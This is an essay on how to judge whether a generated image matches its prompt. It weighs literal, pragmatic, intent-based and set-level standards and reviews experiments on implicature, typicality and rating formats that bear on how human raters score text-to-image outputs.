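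A generated picture needs a standard like this because it usually has no real scene to match. A map of Manhattan has what the philosopher Weber calls a target, the actual street plan, and anyone can check the map against it. The picture of the dog on the sofa is closer to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) calls a genre picture, which represents a kind of thing but no particular instance of it. Nobody can find a wrong number of dogs or legs by comparing the picture with an actual dog.

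### The six pictures under each standard

The entries in the intent column depend on the user, so suppose someone making a card for the owner of a three-legged dog types only "a dog on a sofa".

| Picture | Literal | Pragmatic | Intent (the card maker) | Set-level: does it belong in the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog lying on the seat | Passes | Passes | Fails | Yes, along with other dogs and sofas |
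| Two dogs | Passes | Fails | Fails | Only if the number of dogs counts as open |
| One dog and a cat | Passes | Probably fails | Fails | Only if other animals count as open |
| Front paws on the seat, hind legs on the floor | Borderline | Probably fails | Fails | Perhaps, as a marginal case |
| A dog with three legs | Passes | Fails | Passes | Only if the number of legs counts as open |
| A stuffed toy dog | Depends on the sense of "dog" | Probably fails | Fails | Only if the set should cover both senses |

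The ordinary picture in the top row meets the literal and pragmatic standards but is useless to the card maker. A furniture shop might type the same words to get a picture for its catalogue, and it would find the ordinary picture useful and the three-legged one useless.

### The literal standard

The best argument for the literal standard is that users can predict its effects. Adding a requirement to a prompt can only shrink L, since any picture that satisfies "a dog on a red sofa" also satisfies "a dog on a sofa". P can grow, because added words can cancel a default. For example, "a dog with three legs on a sofa" allows a picture that the shorter prompt excluded. Under the literal standard, users can rule out something they dislike in a picture by adding words, and nobody has to know which defaults a rater had in mind. Raters who expect a bride to wear white and those who expect red can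 still agree that a picture shows a wedding.

The main objection is that absurd pictures pass. A picture of a dog on a sofa satisfies the prompt even if it also shows forty more dogs on the floor and a burning house outside the window. A defender can reply that literal truth is only a minimum, and that absurd pictures will score badly on a separate rating of quality or appeal. Some will, but a well-drawn cat beside the dog is not a defect in quality. Anyone who marks the picture down for the cat is assuming something about what the user meant or wanted. The user could add "with no other animals", but few people would think to do so before seeing the cat.

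A literal rater also has to decide what the picture shows. Greenberg (2013), in *Seven Puzzles of Pictorial Content*, asks whether a pencil portrait of Lady Gaga depicts her as having a nose, lungs or feet, as being a musician, or as having sung "Telephone". Most people would say yes to the nose and no to the song, but the cases in between are harder. The prompt "a musician on a sofa" raises a similar problem. If the picture shows a woman on a sofa with no instrument, it doesn't contradict the prompt, but nothing in it indicates that she is a musician.

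The rater must therefore decide whether a picture has to show what the prompt states or only avoid contradicting it. Hutchinson and colleagues choose the stricter rule for number. They say a generator given "eight tall buildings" should pick a viewpoint and an arrangement that let the viewer count all eight. But a rater can't apply the stricter rule to everything the words imply, since a dog has lungs and nobody expects a picture of a dog to show them.

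Some of Greenberg's other puzzles are about simple shapes. A line drawing of a cube seen straight on is a square, and so is a drawing of a long box seen from its square end. If a generator returned that square for "a cube seen from the front", a rater couldn't tell from the image whether it showed a cube or a box. In the discussion below the post, Greenberg uses Kulvicki's distinction between a picture's bare-bones content, roughly what its geometry fixes, and the fleshed-out content that viewers take it to have. The square's bare-bones content rules out a bird but not the box. Viewers flesh it out with what they know about the world, but they can't be using everything they know, or the portrait would depict Lady Gaga as the singer of "Telephone".

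Literal raters also fill in details that a picture doesn't show. They assume that the dog has a back half behind the cushion and a fourth leg underneath it. The literal standard lets them ignore defaults when they read the prompt, but they still need defaults to interpret the picture.

Greenberg's puzzle about unsteady hands resembles the case of the three-legged dog. Someone drawing a cube slips and leaves an extra curve on one edge. The drawing might depict a cube with a bulge, a cube with a dent, or something else, just as the candidate picture might show a three-legged dog or be a bad picture of a four-legged one. Two theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry give different answers. John Hyman holds that the shapes and colours on a picture's surface fix the shapes and colours of the things in it, whatever the artist intended. If so, the animal in the picture has three legs.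 Catharine Abell, drawing on Grice, holds that a picture depicts an object only if its maker intended it to resemble that object and to bring it to viewers' minds, partly through their recognising this intention. An illustrator could explain whether the missing leg was deliberate. With a generated picture, it is unclear whether anyone had an intention about the legs, since the user didn't mention them and nobody drew them. Abell's theory may therefore give no answer, and a rater who wants one has to rely on the marks on the picture's surface.

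### The pragmatic standard

People write prompts in ordinary language and expect others to read it sensibly. The literal standard does worst where the words are figurative. A picture of animals falling from the sky makes "It's raining cats and dogs" literally true, but nearly everyone who wrote that sentence would want heavy rain. In this case P lies outside L. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) uses the term *figurative vehicle intrusion* for the error in which the literal object of a figure of speech appears in the picture. The study used sentences in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic, and one of its templates instructs the generator to take the sentence's cultural and figurative meaning as visual guidance.

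*T2I-ReasonBench* (2025) builds the same idea into a rating scale. Raters receive a prompt, the idiom it contains and the idiom's meaning, and score the picture from 1 to 5. A picture gets a 5 only if it conveys the prompt's actions, emotions, context and consequences without any added text. A picture that contradicts the prompt's core message gets a 1, even if it contains every object the prompt names. Idioms are an easy case because their figurative meanings are in the dictionary. They show that the literal standard is sometimes wrong, but not that a picture for the prompt "a dog" should never contain two dogs.

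The argument from defaults is closer to the running example. A hand with six fingers is still a hand, so it satisfies the literal standard. *Position* (2026), which argues for keeping formal languages alongside natural ones, mentions users who add instructions such as "no extra fingers" after a generator has failed. These users had assumed that the system shared their knowledge of hands. A rater who follows the literal standard would blame the user for not mentioning the fingers, but the fault seems to lie with the generator. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) provides some related evidence from text chat, reporting that systems serve users better when they understand implicature.

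The pragmatic standard can also explain why some additions improve a picture. For *CITE*, Alikhani, Nag Chowdhury and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers questions about 2,047 pairs of text and photograph from online recipes. About 13 percent of the photographs showed a tool used in the step that the text did not mention. The workers judged that a cook needed the photograph to carry out the step in only about 6 percent of cases, so a reader could have inferred most of the tools. A picture for "stir the sauce" may be literally faithful with or without a spoon, but most people would find it odd without one.

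The objection to the pragmatic standard is that its results depend on the context and the rater. Raters disagree about whether a cat the prompt didn't mention is a harmless detail or an intrusion, and the same rater may judge it differently depending on what the picture is for. Defaults can also reflect prejudice. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that a generator given "a boss addressing workers" may produce a man, because it fills the gap with whatever was common in its training data. A rater who thinks of bosses as men may then score that picture higher than an equally good picture of a woman.

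Researchers can reduce the variation by fixing the context or asking narrower questions. The raters in *T2I-ReasonBench*, for example, don't have to work out what an idiom means. In the recipe study, pairs of workers answered the same questions about 150 items and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But a bare prompt often lacks the obvious purpose that a recipe has. A developer can supply some of the missing context by labelling prompts by how strictly raters should treat additions.

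A defender can answer the objection about prejudice by limiting defaults to details where nearly any user who wanted something else would have said so. Someone who wants a six-fingered hand knows to ask for it, but someone who would be happy with a female boss has no reason to write "a boss, who may be a woman". A picture of a female boss therefore belongs to P even if most raters imagined a man, because frequency alone doesn't create a default. The line is still hard to draw for details like white wedding dresses, because people in one country would mention that they wanted another color, while people in another country would not see that color as an exception.

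### The intent standard

A user writes a prompt to get a picture, and is normally the one who has to use that picture. On this view, the words matter only as evidence of what the user wants. If the card maker needs a three-legged dog, a picture of an ordinary dog doesn't help, even though it fits the prompt and is what most people would have meant.

The user's purpose can even determine what the picture conveys. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines a picture of a boxer in a particular stance. Someone could use it to show a person how to stand, how not to stand, or how a particular man once stood, and nothing in the picture shows which use is meant. The dog with its front paws on the seat is a poor picture of a dog on a sofa for most purposes, but it might be ideal for a leaflet about what dogs should not do. Wittgenstein likewise notes that "Five slabs" can be a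 report or an order, depending on what people are doing with the words. A rater who checks a prompt as if it were a caption may therefore be treating an order as a report.

The usual objection is that the intention is often unformed. Many people who type "a dog on a sofa" have no breed in mind, and perhaps no number. Even a user who visualises the scene may not have settled these details. Among philosophers, pictorialists think that mental images represent things as pictures do, and descriptionalists deny this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination*, citing Ned Block, warns that people often mistake the dispute for one about whether mental images exist. If the descriptionalists are right, a mental image of a dog on a sofa can leave open which end the dog is at, just as the words do. If the pictorialists are right, the image may settle more, but it could still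 leave the sofa's colour open, as a black-and-white photograph does.

Wittgenstein's remarks suggest a reply. He argues that a speaker who orders "Bring me a slab" needn't be thinking of contrasting sentences such as "Bring two slabs". It is enough that the language contains them and that the speaker has mastered it. Similarly, a user could mean one dog without having thought about number. A supporter of the intent standard can then define U by what the user would accept on seeing it, rather than by what they thought as they typed. If the user would reject two dogs at a glance, two dogs are outside U. The definition works less well when the picture changes the user's mind. A person with no breed in mind may see a greyhound and decide that it is just what they wanted, and it seems wrong to say that the picture matched an intention it created.

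Raters also can't observe the user's intention directly, but later prompts provide some evidence of it. *Position* describes a dataset of repeated attempts by users of the image generator Midjourney, whose prompts became longer and more complex as they went on. According to *Position*, users start with a short prompt like "a cat", which covers a large class of pictures, and expect the generator to infer the rest. They add detail when it doesn't. If that's right, the final prompt is a better record of the original intention than the first. But the users also moved towards wording that the generator responded to more reliably, so the changes partly reflect how the generator works. Some of the added detail may also be ideas they got from earlier pictures.

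Asking is more direct, and some systems do ask the user questions before making a picture. A researcher can also have users rate the pictures made for their own prompts. Neither method helps a hired rater who is working with a stranger's prompt. In practice, the rater has to replace U with a guess, and the most reasonable guess will often be P.

### Judging a set of pictures

A generator might answer every request for a dog on a sofa with the same black Labrador on the same leather sofa. Each picture passes the literal and pragmatic standards, and many users will be content, but the generator has a fault that they can see only by comparing its pictures. The fault matters more when the pictures show people. A man is a faithful picture of "a boss", but a thousand pictures of bosses that are all men misrepresent what the word covers. In a sharper example from Hutchinson and colleagues, a portrait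 of a Black woman is harmless in itself, and so is the prompt "an angry person", but a generator that answers the prompt with the portrait may repeat a stereotype, though it takes a run of such pictures to rule out chance.

One of their two strategies for underdetermined prompts, "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", does set a standard for single pictures. It holds that, other things being equal, a picture is better if it fits exactly the scenes that the text fits, which is the set L in the notation above. A sharp picture of one terrier falls far short because it excludes every other breed. A silhouette does better, though no ordinary picture could fully meet the standard.

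"Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", their proposal to return a varied set, is the set-level standard in the strict sense. A system can combine the two strategies, for instance by answering "a boss" with pictures of many different people and a few stick figures. Both strategies require every picture to keep whatever the prompt specifies, so even in a varied set, every picture must include the sofa.

Critics can object that the set-level standard can't be used to judge the one picture that a user receives or a rater sees. One reply is that the standard applies to generators, and people can judge individual pictures by one of the other standards. It is also possible to grade a picture by what it adds to a set. After four Labradors, a terrier adds more than another Labrador would. But the terrier's score would then depend on the other pictures in the set, so a reward model that is given only one picture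 at a time could not learn the rule.

Choosing the range is a more serious difficulty. Hutchinson and colleagues leave that choice open, along with how to measure diversity in a socially appropriate way. A set that covers L needs pictures with two dogs, pictures with forty, and pictures with cats, while a set that covers P needs none of these. So anyone who adopts the set-level standard still has to choose between the literal and pragmatic readings of "a dog".

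Even with an agreed range, there are several ways to count coverage. If a prompt leaves ten yes-or-no details open, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, far more than a user would look through. But two pictures that differ in all ten details show both answers for each one. That is complete coverage if we count answers, but only about 0.2 percent if we count combinations.

If one dog in a hundred belongs to a certain breed, a set of four pictures of randomly chosen real dogs has about a 4 percent chance of including it. A generator that includes the breed on purpose makes it a quarter of the set. This hardly matters for dogs, but for the prompt "a boss" the developer has to decide whether the pictures should match the present mix of bosses or show the variety of people who could be one.

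## Laboratory experiments on sentences and pictures

Psychologists and linguists have tested literal and pragmatic readings in the laboratory for more than twenty years, mostly with the word "some". "Some of the boxes have a token" is literally true when every box has one, just as "a dog on a sofa" is literally true of a sofa with two dogs. The sentence is then underinformative, because a stronger one ("all of the boxes") is also true. Experimenters usually assume that a person who rejects it has drawn the implicature "not all". The share of people who reject such sentences runs from a few percent to nearly everyone, depending on the task and the answers available, so two researchers could show the same picture to similar raters and report opposite verdicts.

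### Asking, checking, changing and choosing

Geurts and Pouscoulous (2009), in *Embedded implicatures?!?*, gave 29 Dutch-speaking students the sentence "Some of the B's are in the box on the left" in two tasks. In one, the students said whether the sentence implies that not all the B's are in that box, and 62 percent said it does. In the other, they looked at a drawing with all the B's in the left-hand box and said whether the sentence described it correctly, and only 34 percent said it didn't. A habit of saying "yes" doesn't explain the low rejection rate, because the students got 97 percent of the other drawings right, and half of those called for a "no".

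Geurts and Pouscoulous suspect that the question about implication inflates the rate. Asking whether "not all" follows makes people consider "all", which might not have crossed their minds. People also endorse a conclusion more readily than they draw it themselves. Similarly, a rater may say, when asked, that "a dog" means one dog, and then accept a picture of two. A designer who relies on colleagues' answers about what a prompt implies will probably overestimate how many raters reject a picture of two dogs.

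Thirty-four percent is low even for tasks that ask people to judge whether a sentence is true. Van Tiel (2013), in *Embedded scalars and typicality*, reports that roughly 60 percent of participants in a series of experiments rejected sentences like "Some elephants have trunks." Those sentences clash with common knowledge rather than with a drawing, and perhaps people object to them more because it is hard to imagine why anyone would say them.

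Geurts and Pouscoulous also tested sentences about wishes and obligations, which matter here because a prompt is more like a request than a report. They asked 61 French-speaking art students, in two groups, what the sentences implied. More than 90 percent inferred from "Fred heard some of the Verdi operas" that he hadn't heard them all. But only 32 percent inferred from "Betty wants Fred to hear some of the Verdi operas" that she wants him not to hear them all, and only 3 percent inferred from "Fred has to hear some of the Verdi operas" that he isn't allowed to hear the rest. If raters understand "a dog on a sofa" as "I want a picture with a dog on a sofa", these results suggest that most would not conclude that a second dog is unwelcome.

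An experiment that Pouscoulous and colleagues published in 2007 seems to point the other way. Katsos (2017), in *Methods in the acquisition of implicature*, describes the design. The 147 children aged four to eight and 21 adults changed a display to fit a sentence, rather than judging the sentence. Of these experiments, this task is the closest to making a picture from a prompt. Participants heard "I would like some of the boxes to have a token" when every box already had one. The display already fit the literal meaning, so only a listener who took "some" to mean "not all" would need to remove a token. Most participants removed tokens, including 25 of the 34 four-year-olds, and older children did so more often. In the same team's judgment task, by contrast, 91 percent of the children accepted "Some turtles are in the boxes" when all the turtles were.

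This difference can't be attributed entirely to the type of task, because the tasks also differed in other ways. The judgment task used the French word *certains* for "some" and included distracting items, whereas the task with tokens used *quelques* and had no distractors. In a further experiment, nine-year-olds drew the inference more often with *quelques*, although the choice of word made no difference to adults.

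The instruction may also have led people to act. If every box already has a token, "I would like some of the boxes to have a token" is pointless when read literally, so a helpful listener looks for something to change. Betty's wish about the operas has a point on either reading, because Fred hasn't heard them yet. A prompt is like Betty's wish in this respect, because the generator starts with no picture. The token experiment therefore supports the pragmatic reading of prompts less strongly than its percentages suggest.

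People show a clearer preference when they choose between displays. Van Tiel describes an experiment in which Charles Clifton and Chad Dube (2010) paired "Some of the stars are in the box on the left" with two drawings, one with all the stars in the box and one with only some of them there. Participants chose the "only some" drawing 71 percent of the time, "both" 24 percent, the "all" drawing 3 percent and "neither" 2 percent. Van Tiel objects that offering "both" and "neither" makes the task unclear, because participants may judge which drawings are adequate when the question was which is best. A form that compares two generated images without offering "both" would make many people who would have given that answer vote for one image.

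Katsos and Bishop (2011), in *Pragmatic tolerance*, tested a case much like the dog and the cat. Fifteen five-year-olds and ten adults heard sentences such as "The dog painted the triangle" and chose one of four pictures. The dog had painted only the triangle, only the heart, the triangle and the heart, or the triangle and a star. Three of these pictures make the sentence literally true. The adults made a single error in the whole experiment, and for sentences of this kind the children chose the picture with nothing added 91 percent of the time. Raters are therefore much less likely to choose a picture with an addition if they can choose the same scene without it. The experiment doesn't show whether the participants would have rejected the picture with both the triangle and the heart painted if they had seen it alone.

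### How many answers a rater can give

Katsos and Bishop had already used the same sentences in a yes/no task. Twenty children aged five and six and twenty university students helped a cartoon character, Mr. Caveman, learn English by saying whether his answers were right. In one story, a mouse carried off all five carrots, and Mr. Caveman said it picked up "some of the carrots". In another, a dog painted a triangle and a heart, and he mentioned only the triangle. The children rejected 29 percent of these underinformative answers, while the adults rejected all of them.

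However, the adults objected only indirectly in 12 percent of the cases with "some" and in 33 percent of the cases with an unmentioned object, as in "yes, but he also painted the heart". A form with only "yes" and "no" boxes would have forced these adults to choose one. None of the adults hedged about false sentences.

Next, 18 children and 10 adults rewarded Mr. Caveman with a small, a big or a huge strawberry. Every adult gave the huge one for true and informative sentences, the big one for underinformative sentences, and the small one for false sentences. The children gave the big one for 87 percent of the underinformative sentences. So the children in the yes/no task had probably noticed the same fault but didn't think it serious enough for a "no". Katsos and Bishop call this attitude pragmatic tolerance.

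Adults who answer "yes" may notice the fault too. Katsos reports an experiment with Kyriakos Antoniou and Chris Cummins in which 40 English speakers judged the sentence "Some of the cards have a star." When all five cards had a star, which made the sentence underinformative, they answered "true" 68 percent of the time. Those answers took 1,191 milliseconds on average, compared with 905 when three cards had a star. Sixteen people accepted the sentence almost every time, and 14 of them took longer when it was underinformative. A file of ratings for the two-dog picture would record a quick "yes" and a hesitant one as the same answer.

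Jasbi, Waldon and Degen (2019), in *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate*, varied how many answers participants could choose from. Two hundred online participants saw cards showing one or two animals and judged a blindfolded character's guesses about them. Different groups had two, three, four or five possible answers, ranging from "wrong" to "right". One guess was "There is a cat on the card" when the card showed a cat and a dog.

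| Possible answers | "Wrong" | In between | "Right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 14% | not offered | 86% |
| Three | 8% | 12% | 80% |
| Four | 2% | 71% | 27% |
| Five | 2% | 74% | 24% |

A researcher who offered two answers would conclude that 14 percent of responses showed an implicature. With five answers, the figure is 2 percent if only "wrong" counts as evidence and 76 percent if anything short of "right" does. Nearly all the responses in between were "kinda right". The people in the four groups presumably saw the card similarly, and the extra answers let most of them express a reservation that the yes/no form had hidden.

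The answer format can also change how two cases compare. When Bob guessed "There is a cat or a dog on the card" and the card showed both, 38 percent of the yes/no answers were "wrong", so this guess did much worse than "There is a cat." But if the five answers count as scores from 1 to 5, the averages are almost equal, about 4.15 for "a cat" and 4.10 for "a cat or a dog", because more people gave the second guess the lowest score but more also gave it the highest. A developer ranking pictures could therefore get a clear order from yes/no votes but a tie from average scores.

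People also give partial credit for false statements, so a middle score doesn't always mean "true, but something is off". When Bob guessed "There is a cat and a dog on the card" and only one of them was there, the group given four answer options chose "wrong" 46 percent of the time, "kinda wrong" 32 percent and "kinda right" 19 percent. A picture of a dog without a sofa might similarly earn some points for the dog, so on a graded scale it could score closer to the two-dog picture than a literal or a pragmatic standard would place it.

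Jasbi and colleagues gave Bob a blindfold because "or" normally suggests that the speaker doesn't know which alternative is true. But since Bob couldn't see the card, his not mentioning a dog was no evidence that the card didn't show one. Even so, three quarters of the answers from the group with five options fell short of "right", perhaps because people were scoring how much of the card he had guessed. The user of an image generator also writes the prompt before the picture exists, and a rater might deduct points for the cat simply because the prompt covers only part of what the picture shows.

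Jasbi and colleagues connect answers with pragmatic reasoning in a different way, proposing that people who judge a sentence are estimating how likely a speaker would be to use it for that situation. The rational speech act model can't predict ratings without an assumption of this kind. In the earlier example, a speaker who sees two dogs says "a dog" a third of the time, and a speaker who sees one dog always does. Suppose that raters answer "yes" whenever this probability is above a quarter, and give full marks only when it is above three quarters. The two-dog picture then gets a "yes" on a yes/no form and a middling score on a graded scale. The cut-offs are invented, but with any similar pair, a rater can give these two verdicts with a single reading of "a dog".

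Rating forms could also offer an explicit option for unclear cases. Geurts and Pouscoulous tried this with 22 linguistics students in London, who could answer "true", "false" or "could be either" after a lesson on ambiguity. The students chose "could be either" 70 percent of the time for ambiguous sentences such as "All the figures are orange and green", where each figure may have both colours or only one. They chose it 6 percent of the time for sentences such as "All the squares are connected with some of the circles". Raters would therefore probably use such an option for the stuffed dog, whose acceptability depends on the sense of "dog". They are less likely to use it for the second dog, though the experiment placed "some" after words such as "all", where implicatures seem to be weaker than in a plain sentence.

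### Implicature or typicality

A low score for the two-dog picture doesn't prove that the rater drew an implicature. Katsos and Bishop point out that someone who has just watched the dog paint a triangle and a heart can object to "The dog painted the triangle" because it leaves out the heart, without inferring that the speaker meant "only the triangle". Kissine and De Brabanter challenge the standard interpretation of rejected "some" sentences on similar grounds in *Pragmatic responses to under-informative some-statements are not scalar implicatures*.

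Katsos and Bishop think that tasks in which people change a situation are better evidence of implicature, since a sentence can be underinformative only when it describes something that already exists. In *Embedded implicature in a new interactive paradigm*, Benz, Gotzner and Raithel likewise replaced sentence judgments with a task in which people produce, understand and act on messages, so that the purpose of the conversation is fixed.

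This distinction matters for generated images because the rater sees a finished picture, so the prompt looks like a caption. "A dog on a sofa" is a poor caption for a picture of two dogs, but a rater who marks the picture down for that reason has judged how well the prompt describes the picture, and may not have considered what the user wanted.

Another possibility is that the rating measures typicality, or how good an example something is of what the words describe. A robin and a penguin are both birds, but most people consider the robin a better example. Similarly, a picture of one dog might be a better example of "a dog on a sofa" than a picture of two, even for a rater who doesn't think the user ruled out a second dog.

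Linguists have debated these two explanations in discussing an experiment by Emmanuel Chemla and Benjamin Spector (2011). Participants saw drawings of six letters, each surrounded by circles, and marked on a continuous bar how well "Every letter is connected to some of its circles" fitted each drawing. The sentence is literally true if every letter is connected to at least one of its circles. By the usual reasoning about stronger alternatives, it also implicates that not every letter is connected to all its circles. Chemla and Spector wanted to know whether people also give it a stronger reading, on which each letter is connected to some *but not all* of its circles. Such a reading would be a problem for Grice's account, which derives implicatures from whole statements and not from a word inside one.

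Van Tiel gives the average ratings. The last column of the table is a calculation explained below, multiplied by 100.

| Letters connected to no circles | To some but not all | To all | Average rating | Calculated from typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 24 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 44 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 63 | 54 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 73 | 70 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 99 | 100 |

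Chemla and Spector compared the last two steps in the table. In each step, two letters change from "all" to "some but not all", but the rating rises by 10 points in the first of these steps and by 26 in the second. They accepted that typicality explains many of the differences in the table, but argued that the size of the final jump shows a second cause, which is that only the drawing in the bottom row satisfies the implicature.

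Van Tiel argues that typicality explains all the differences. He notes that the rating rises by 24 points from the top row to the third, even though the sentence is literally false of both drawings and no implicature distinguishes them. However, four letters change between those rows and only two in the final step, which weakens the comparison.

His argument from truth judgments is better. Geurts and Pouscoulous had shown 26 Dutch students a drawing in which every square was connected with at least some of the circles and one was connected with all of them. Every student accepted "All the squares are connected with some of the circles" as true. When asked about implication instead, 46 percent agreed that the sentence meant "some but not all". If the stronger reading were part of what the sentence communicates, at least a few students should have rejected the sentence, as many people do with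 plain "some" sentences. Typicality predicts no rejections. A speaker who says "Fred sees a bird" doesn't convey that it is a robin, so nobody calls the sentence false when the bird is a penguin.

The large final step in the ratings doesn't require a second cause either. *Typicality made familiar*, a commentary on the dispute, reports that a measure based on averaged typicality accurately predicts Chemla and Spector's ratings. The measure comes from Geurts and van Tiel's *Embedded scalars* (2013). The average can be an ordinary mean or a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to bad examples.

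A small calculation shows how this works. Give a letter a typicality of 1 if it is connected to some but not all of its circles, 0.44 if it is connected to all, and 0.1 if it is connected to none. The harmonic mean for the sixth row of the table is then

6 / (4/1 + 2/0.44) ≈ 0.70.

The calculated score rises by 16 points at the sixth row and by 30 at the seventh, reproducing the pattern that Chemla and Spector attributed to implicature. The close match shows that typicality alone can produce an unusually large step, but not that typicality is the right explanation, because the values 0.44 and 0.1 are chosen to fit the data.

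Typicality is less able to explain judgments of sentences like "Exactly one letter is connected to some of its circles." Suppose one letter is connected to only some of its circles and another is connected to all of them. The sentence is true if "some" means "some but not all", because only one letter meets the description, but false if "some" allows "all", because both do. Chemla and Spector found evidence for the "not all" reading, but when Geurts and Pouscoulous tested a similar sentence with "exactly two", none of their Dutch students accepted it for a drawing that made it true only on that reading. Van Tiel concedes that typicality doesn't straightforwardly explain the "not all" reading, though he and Geurts have proposed another account within Grice's framework.

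A researcher could separate the two explanations for pictures by varying what the user could have said instead. For example, the researcher could tell raters that users choose their prompts from a fixed menu. If the menu includes "two dogs on a sofa", choosing "a dog on a sofa" is evidence against a second dog. If the menu has only one prompt about dogs, choosing it is not evidence about their number. So if the two-dog picture scored low because of an implicature, its rating should rise when "two dogs on a sofa" is removed from the menu. If it scored low because it is a poor example of "a dog on a sofa", its rating should not change.

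Judith Degen and Michael Tanenhaus published a similar test in 2015. Participants saw a machine with 13 gumballs release some or all of them, then rated how natural it was to say "You got some of the gumballs." Ratings were highest for intermediate quantities. They dropped when all 13 came out, as the implicature "not all" predicts, but they were also lower for very small numbers, even though "not all" is true there. When the experiment included statements with number words, the ratings of "some" for small numbers fell further, although the machine and gumballs were the same. So the other words a speaker could have used affect at least how natural a sentence sounds. Supporters of typicality could reply that people's idea of a good example of "some" also shifts with context.

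If the result extends to images, the other prompts in a batch could affect the rating of the two-dog picture. Raters who have just judged "two dogs" and "three cats" have been reminded that users can specify a number, so they may be stricter about the second dog than raters who have seen only prompts like "a beach at sunset".

### Number words and "a"

People are stricter about number words than about "some". In an experiment by Anna Papafragou and Julien Musolino (2003), 30 Greek five-year-olds and 30 adults judged descriptions of short scenes, such as "Two of the horses jumped over the fence" when three had jumped. Adults overwhelmingly rejected this, and they also rejected "some" when "all" was true. The children mostly accepted "some" but rejected the number sentences reliably more often. In the experiment with boxes and tokens, when the request was for two boxes to have a token, participants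 removed a surplus token without hesitation. People should therefore judge a picture of four dogs for "three dogs" more harshly than they judge "some" used for "all", perhaps because the exact number is part of what the words mean.

In a second experiment, Papafragou and Musolino first gave the children practice with clumsy descriptions, such as "a small animal with fluffy ears", and asked whether the puppet Minnie had said it well or the children could say it better. The stories also made it clearer which information was important. The children then rejected many more underinformative sentences. Instructions for image raters often include worked examples, and an example that penalises an unrequested object would probably have a similar effect.

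None of these experiments paired "a" with two things of the same kind. Jasbi and colleagues tested "a cat" with a cat and a dog, so their results apply more directly to an added cat than to a second dog. Raters might mind a second dog less than an added cat because the word "dog" covers both animals, or more because the contrast between "a dog" and "two dogs" is so familiar. Since "a" probably means "at least one" literally, the results would most likely match those for other underinformative sentences, with most raters accepting two dogs on a yes/no form, giving them a lower score on a graded scale, and choosing the single dog in a direct comparison.

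### Tall objects and things above other things

Ratings can also vary because a word is vague. In 2008, David Barner and Jesse Snedeker showed four-year-olds nine unfamiliar objects called "pimwits", from one to nine inches high, and the children picked out the tall ones. Adding four taller or four shorter pimwits shifted the children's choices, so they were judging height against the other pimwits. Adding objects that looked different and had another name did not shift their choices, but it did when the experimenters called those objects pimwits too.

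What counts as tall therefore depends partly on the noun. For the prompt "a tall dog beside a sofa", raters should compare the dog with other dogs, not with the sofa. But a picture usually contains few other dogs, so they have to rely on memory, and possibly on the last few pictures they rated. Someone who has just rated several Great Danes may not count a Labrador as tall.

Gordon Logan and Daniel Sadler (1996) studied spatial words by placing an O in the middle of an invisible seven-by-seven grid and an X in one of the other 48 positions. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how well a sentence such as "The X is above the O" described the display. Ratings were highest when the X was directly over the O, lower when it was higher than the O but off to one side, and lowest when it was level with the O or below it. The word "above" thus has clear, acceptable and bad cases, with a gradual change between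 them.

The picture of the dog with its front paws on the seat and hind legs on the floor could get a middling average score because every rater finds it a borderline case of "on", or because each rater draws a clear boundary in a different place. Researchers would need each rater's score on a graded scale to tell which, because yes/no answers might split evenly in both cases.

### Details that a sentence brings to mind

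Other experiments have tested whether people fill in details that a sentence leaves unstated. Robert Stanfield and Rolf Zwaan (2001) had participants read a sentence such as "John put the pencil in the cup" or "John put the pencil in the drawer," then look at a picture of an object and say whether the sentence had mentioned it. The right answer for a pencil was "yes" whatever its orientation, but participants answered faster when the orientation matched the one the sentence implied, upright for the cup and horizontal for the drawer.

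Zwaan, Stanfield and Yaxley (2002) found a similar effect for shape. After reading about an eagle in the sky, people were quicker to recognise an eagle with its wings spread than one with its wings folded, and the reverse held for an eagle in a nest. The effect also appeared when people only had to name the pictured object. This suggests that readers imagine a fairly specific scene even when the task gives them no reason to.

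The evidence for shape has held up better than the evidence for orientation. In 2012, Zwaan and Diane Pecher repeated the experiments online and found both effects again, but the shape effect was larger. A later project led by Sau-Chin Chen tested orientation in 18 languages with nearly 4,000 participants and found no compelling evidence of the effect. Readers of "a dog on a sofa" may therefore not all imagine the dog in the same position.

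Even the effect for shape is only a difference in speed. Participants still recognised the eagle with folded wings as an eagle, and nobody asked them whether it suited the sentence. A rater with no time limit can notice that a picture differs from the one they imagined and decide the difference doesn't matter. The eagles were also normal in both positions, whereas the three-legged dog is unusual in any position. A reader may well picture a dog lying down on reading "sofa", but these results give no reason to expect the reader to mark down a standing dog.

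## How people rate generated images

In the laboratory experiments, the experimenters usually chose one respect in which the drawings differed. A low rating for a generated image is harder to interpret, because the image can depart from its prompt in several ways at once and raters may also dislike how it looks. The most informative studies asked raters several different questions about the same images or had them explain their answers.

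### Four formats for the same images

Wiles and colleagues had 40 people rate images that four generators made from about 2,000 prompts. Raters used four rating formats, each with a way to express doubt.

| Format | What raters did | Possible answers | Use of "Unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded scale | Answered "How consistent is the image with the prompt?" | 1 to 5, or "Unsure" | The prompt is unclear |
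| Word by word | Marked each word of the prompt | Aligned, not aligned, unsure | The rater can't tell whether the word fits |
| Checklist | Answered questions such as "Is there an owl?" | Yes, no, invalid, or one of two kinds of doubt | The rater doesn't know, or finds the question subjective |
| Side by side | Answered "Which image is more consistent?" | Left, right, unsure | The rater can't choose |

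Side by side, "Unsure" is also the only answer for someone who thinks that both images fit perfectly.

Raters expressed far more doubt when rating word by word or on a checklist than on a graded scale. About half the prompts were written to test particular skills, such as counting or colour. For these, between 2 and 4 percent of the ratings on the graded scale were "Unsure", depending on the generator, compared with 18 to 26 percent word by word and 30 to 33 percent on the checklist. People can evidently be unsure about part of an image and still give it an overall score. A rater who can't decide whether the dog with its hind legs on the floor is "on" the sofa can say so when rating word by word. On the graded scale, the same rater might give the picture a 4, which looks like a mild complaint rather than doubt.

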